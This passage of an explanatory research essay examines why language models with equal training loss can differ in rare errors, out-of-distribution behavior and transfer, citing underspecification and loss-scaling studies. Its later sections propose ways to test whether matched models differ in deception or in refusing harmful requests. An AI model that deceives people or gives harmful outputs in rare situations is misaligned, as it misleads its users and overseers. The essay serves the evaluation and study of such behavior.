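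The two explanations make different predictions when the data stay fixed and the training method changes. If the data determine the best representation, every training method that finds it should give the same result. In Ziyin and Chuang's theory, switching from stochastic gradient descent to infinitesimal steps, or adding weight decay, should make the networks' representations less similar. Ziyin and Chuang also predict that transforming the labels should change the representation while transforming the inputs should not, and they note that experiments have not yet confirmed the effect of the labels.

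## Why models with equal loss can behave differently

Two language models with the same loss can respond very differently in rare situations, on unfamiliar inputs, or after further training. Loss still predicts average benchmark results well among models trained on the same data. Few experiments have tested whether it also predicts behavior that matters for safety.

### A large error in a rare situation

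Suppose that a particular situation arises once in a million tokens, and that a model matching the true frequencies gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.01 there. A second model gives it a probability of 0.99 and is otherwise identical. If we group all harmless continuations together, the second model's average extra loss in that situation is

0.99 log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 log 99 ≈ 4.5 nats,

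where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. Spread over a million tokens, this comes to 0.0000045 nats per token, far too little to see in a loss curve. In the earlier example of a scaling law, with 10 billion training tokens, a reducible loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.1, another 450,000 tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. But if each model processed a trillion tokens, the situation would arise about a million times. The first model would choose the harmful continuation about 10,000 times and the second about 990,000 times.

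A low loss limits how common large errors can be. If a model's loss is 0.1 nats above the lowest possible value, errors that each add 4.5 nats to a token's loss can affect at most 0.1/4.5, or 2.2 percent, of tokens. Another model with the same loss may make its errors on entirely different tokens.

### Inputs outside the training data

Loss on the training distribution gives no guarantee about inputs outside it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in training, and its target is their common value. Every function of the form

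f(x₁, x₂) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂

then has a loss of zero. For the input (1, −1), the output is 2a − 1, which can be any number at all. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the two inputs would still be equal.

The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently when deployed.

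McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the random order of the examples. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

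The two results are compatible if such pairs are rare in the standard test. A test made up entirely of them would spread the scores over 66.2 percentage points, while the actual spread on the standard test was 1.2 points. If nothing else offset their effect, such pairs could make up at most about 2 percent of its questions.

On a related group of sentences, the copies that did relatively well used grammar, while the others did something close to checking which words the two sentences shared. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work showing that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. The difference in strategy was therefore detectable in the weights but not in the standard score.

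Some of the variation between training runs is only noise from a limited set of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two BERT models 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. This noise cannot explain McCoy and colleagues' results. If all their copies had the same ability and answered 100 questions independently, the scores would have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points.

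### Equal loss before further training

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, and models with the same pretraining loss can respond differently to this. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied the problem with artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. In one experiment, models learned to fill in missing words in sentences from an artificial grammar. The researchers then froze each model and trained a new linear layer to identify hidden grammatical symbols:

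| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same transformer, with an added objective meant to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss but transfers worst. It predicts every missing word as well as possible, but it doesn't represent the grammar in a form that a linear layer can use. The gap of 0.002 between the two transformers is small by ordinary standards, but it is more than 400 times the amount that the rare error described above adds to the average loss.

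Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and models kept improving on the new tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer's preference for flat solutions, which they measure by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, Tr H. Text remains unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the gradients of individual examples never vanish. At the lowest possible loss, their covariance equals the Hessian, which makes the noise strongest in the sharpest directions. They proved that, for small learning rates η and one example per step, stochastic gradient descent then drifts among the best solutions along

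dθ/dt = −¼ ∇ Tr H,

with the gradient restricted to directions that keep the loss at its minimum. One unit of time is 1/η² steps, so the drift is slow. The proof assumes that the solutions with the lowest loss form a smooth, connected surface.

They also proved that the flattest solution is the one that transfers to another task in a simple language of matching brackets. A small transformer can find a missing bracket by counting left and right brackets or by combining many random features. Both methods have zero loss, but only the flattest solution is certain to carry over to counting the imbalance between left and right brackets in arbitrary strings.

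More recently, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found differences in models trained on real text. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they varied weight decay during pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks. In the group with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.6088. Raising it to 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. This group contains only four pretrained models, although smaller ones showed the same advantage for weight decay above 0.1.

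The shape of a network may matter too, but the evidence is less clear. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared two conventional transformers with 3 billion parameters, one with 512 layers of width 1,024 and the other with 128 layers of width 2,048, counting attention and feed-forward blocks as separate layers. The wide model had a lower training loss, but its average benchmark score was almost the same as the deep model's (52.2 and 52.3). The deep model scored higher on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems (38.1 to 35.3).

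These models differ in both depth and peak learning rate, which was twice as high for the deep model. At the wide model's learning rate, the deep model scored only 31.1 on GSM-8K and 49.4 on average. The comparison therefore supports the claim that training loss and benchmarks can rank models differently, but it doesn't show that depth itself improves reasoning.

### When loss predicts capability

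Other experiments found that loss predicts performance well across very different models, provided that their pretraining data are the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relationship followed a loss-to-loss law of the form

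L_test − E_test = K (L_text − E_text)^κ,

where each E is an irreducible loss, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Such a law follows if the reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α) on general text and D^(−β) on the test, where D is the amount of data. Eliminating D gives κ = β/α. This derivation also suggests why architecture might not affect the law. If a better architecture has the same effect as multiplying D by a constant, it moves a model further along the same curve.

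Changing the pretraining data shifted the curves substantially. Model size, context length and the optimizer settings tested had almost no effect, and the tokenizer and architecture had little. The table compares Llama, a transformer, with the attention-free Mamba. Each model had about 420 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens:

| Pretraining data | Model | Loss on similar text | Average test loss | MMLU loss | ARC-Easy loss |
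|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

On MMLU, switching the training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised the loss by about 3, while switching architecture changed it by at most 0.29. Architecture made more difference on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the losses of the two FineWeb-Edu models differed by 0.46. That is almost as much as the 0.52 difference between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4.

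A model can also have a predictable test loss and still be unable to do the task. The loss of the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu followed the law, but the models never did better than guessing on the harder ARC-Challenge questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve have similar representations or behavior.

A single curve can also relate loss to benchmark results across different ways of using the same data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from one text collection. Some models were trained on the text once, some on repeated text, and others also on paraphrases. When they plotted average benchmark results against loss on held-out text, all the models fell on one curve. They conclude that this loss is enough to predict capability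 whatever the training setup, but their evidence comes from averages over several benchmarks and from small models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity–capability correspondence, where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. They rely on it to draw conclusions about capability from the losses of small models, but they also cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

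Loss on a common text is a much poorer guide to capability when models have different pretraining data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that publicly available models with the same average loss could have different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They then used a weighted average of the token losses, with weights learned from other models' benchmark results. This predicted scores with a mean squared error of about 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 3 percentage points. The individual token losses therefore contained much of the information missing from the plain average.

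The same approach would expose the rare error in the opening example. If an engineer gave weight only to tokens in the situation where the error occurs, the two models' losses would differ by 4.5 nats. But the engineer would first have to know which situation to look for.

### How both sets of results can hold

Average capability on common tasks is an aggregate statistic, so it can be predictable even when individual skills are not. Suppose a benchmark depends equally on 400 skills, and each skill varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average then has a standard deviation of only 10/√400, or 0.5 points. A researcher who wants the benchmark score can ignore the differences between runs, but a safety tester checking one skill has to account for its 10-point standard deviation.

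The weight-decay study fits both sets of results. Before fine-tuning, the models with weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 scored 61, 60 and 56 percent on a group of common benchmarks, the order expected from their losses. The models with higher losses did better only after fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay had almost no effect on their loss-to-loss curves, but they tried only values up to 0.1 and did not fine-tune their models.

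Even when the training data is fixed, lower loss does not always mean better results on other tasks. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained transformers to fill in missing symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict chemical and biological properties in 36 tasks. Larger models usually had lower loss and better results. But when one model trained for longer on the same data, its loss kept falling while its results after fine-tuning soon stopped improving. When they froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top, lower loss was associated with worse results in 26 of the 36 tasks.

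This happened even though the model kept getting better at filling in symbols for the molecules in those tasks. Its loss measured how well it predicted the descriptions, but the tasks required information about the molecules that the descriptions do not state. Language benchmarks are often closer to the pretraining task, since a model can answer a question by continuing the text, and that may be why loss predicts their results better.

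Liu and colleagues found that flatter models transferred better when pretraining losses were equal. Sagawa and Kojima's study is evidence that flatness can't replace loss in general, since neither the Hessian measure of flatness nor a second alternative to loss reliably predicted results on molecules.

### Deception, refusal and other dispositions

Few studies compare safety-related behavior in models matched on loss or benchmark score, including deception, refusal of harmful requests, and how training on one narrow task changes behavior elsewhere. Studies of grammar and reasoning show that models with equal scores can differ greatly, but they don't show how much such models differ in safety-related behavior.

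The weight-decay study includes the closest experiment. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions combined with 300 to 2,000 safety-related ones. They gave the models 100 harmful prompts, and an automated scorer rated each response's harmfulness from 0 to 4. They report that pretraining with higher weight decay than usual improved results here too. A pretraining setting chosen without safety in mind may therefore affect how well later safety training works. But the models were not matched on loss, and the experiment used only one safety dataset.

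A hundred prompts are also too few to reveal rare failures. If a model gives no harmful response in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

The BERT experiment suggests an affordable way to compare matched models. Researchers could give 100 copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, changing only the random seed. They would keep the copies with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests, then compare how often these copies deceive or refuse in unfamiliar situations. A second version would also vary the pretraining seed, which would cost far more. If behavior varied widely between copies, researchers could not assume that a finding about one copy holds for the rest.

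### Carrying a behavioral finding to another model

Applying a finding about one model to another requires evidence from models that differ in the same ways as those two. Tests on copies trained with different random seeds support claims about another such copy, but not about a successor with new pretraining data. Testing more copies also supports stronger claims. If ten independently trained copies all refuse a certain request, as many as 26 percent of future copies might still comply, because at that rate the chance of ten refusals is about 5 percent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100 copies, that limit falls to 3 percent.

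The tests must also include inputs for which the plausible explanations of a model's behavior predict different outputs. A few sentences with subject and object swapped separated the BERT copies that used grammar from those that matched words, which more questions from the standard test would not have done. Similarly, a model that refuses dangerous requests might respond to their meaning or only to certain words. A tester could find out which by using harmless requests that contain those words and dangerous ones that don't.

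Targeted tests need few samples once someone knows what to test. If a tester can recreate the rare situation in the opening example, ten responses from each model are enough to tell the models apart, since one should give about ten harmful continuations and the other probably none. With random sampling, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to confirm that the failure rate is below one in a million.

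Further training can make two models that behaved alike diverge, so researchers should repeat the tests after each model's final stage of training. Evidence about internal mechanisms could extend a finding to untested inputs. Researchers would need to locate the mechanism in both models and show that changing it alters the behavior in each, because networks that give the same answers may use different circuits.

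The most direct check is to predict a new model's behavior before testing it. Lourie and colleagues do this with scaling laws, fitting them to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and keeping a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. A researcher could similarly use several existing models to predict how often a new one will refuse a specified set of requests, then measure the actual rate. If the new model will have different pretraining data, some of the existing models should also differ in their pretraining data.
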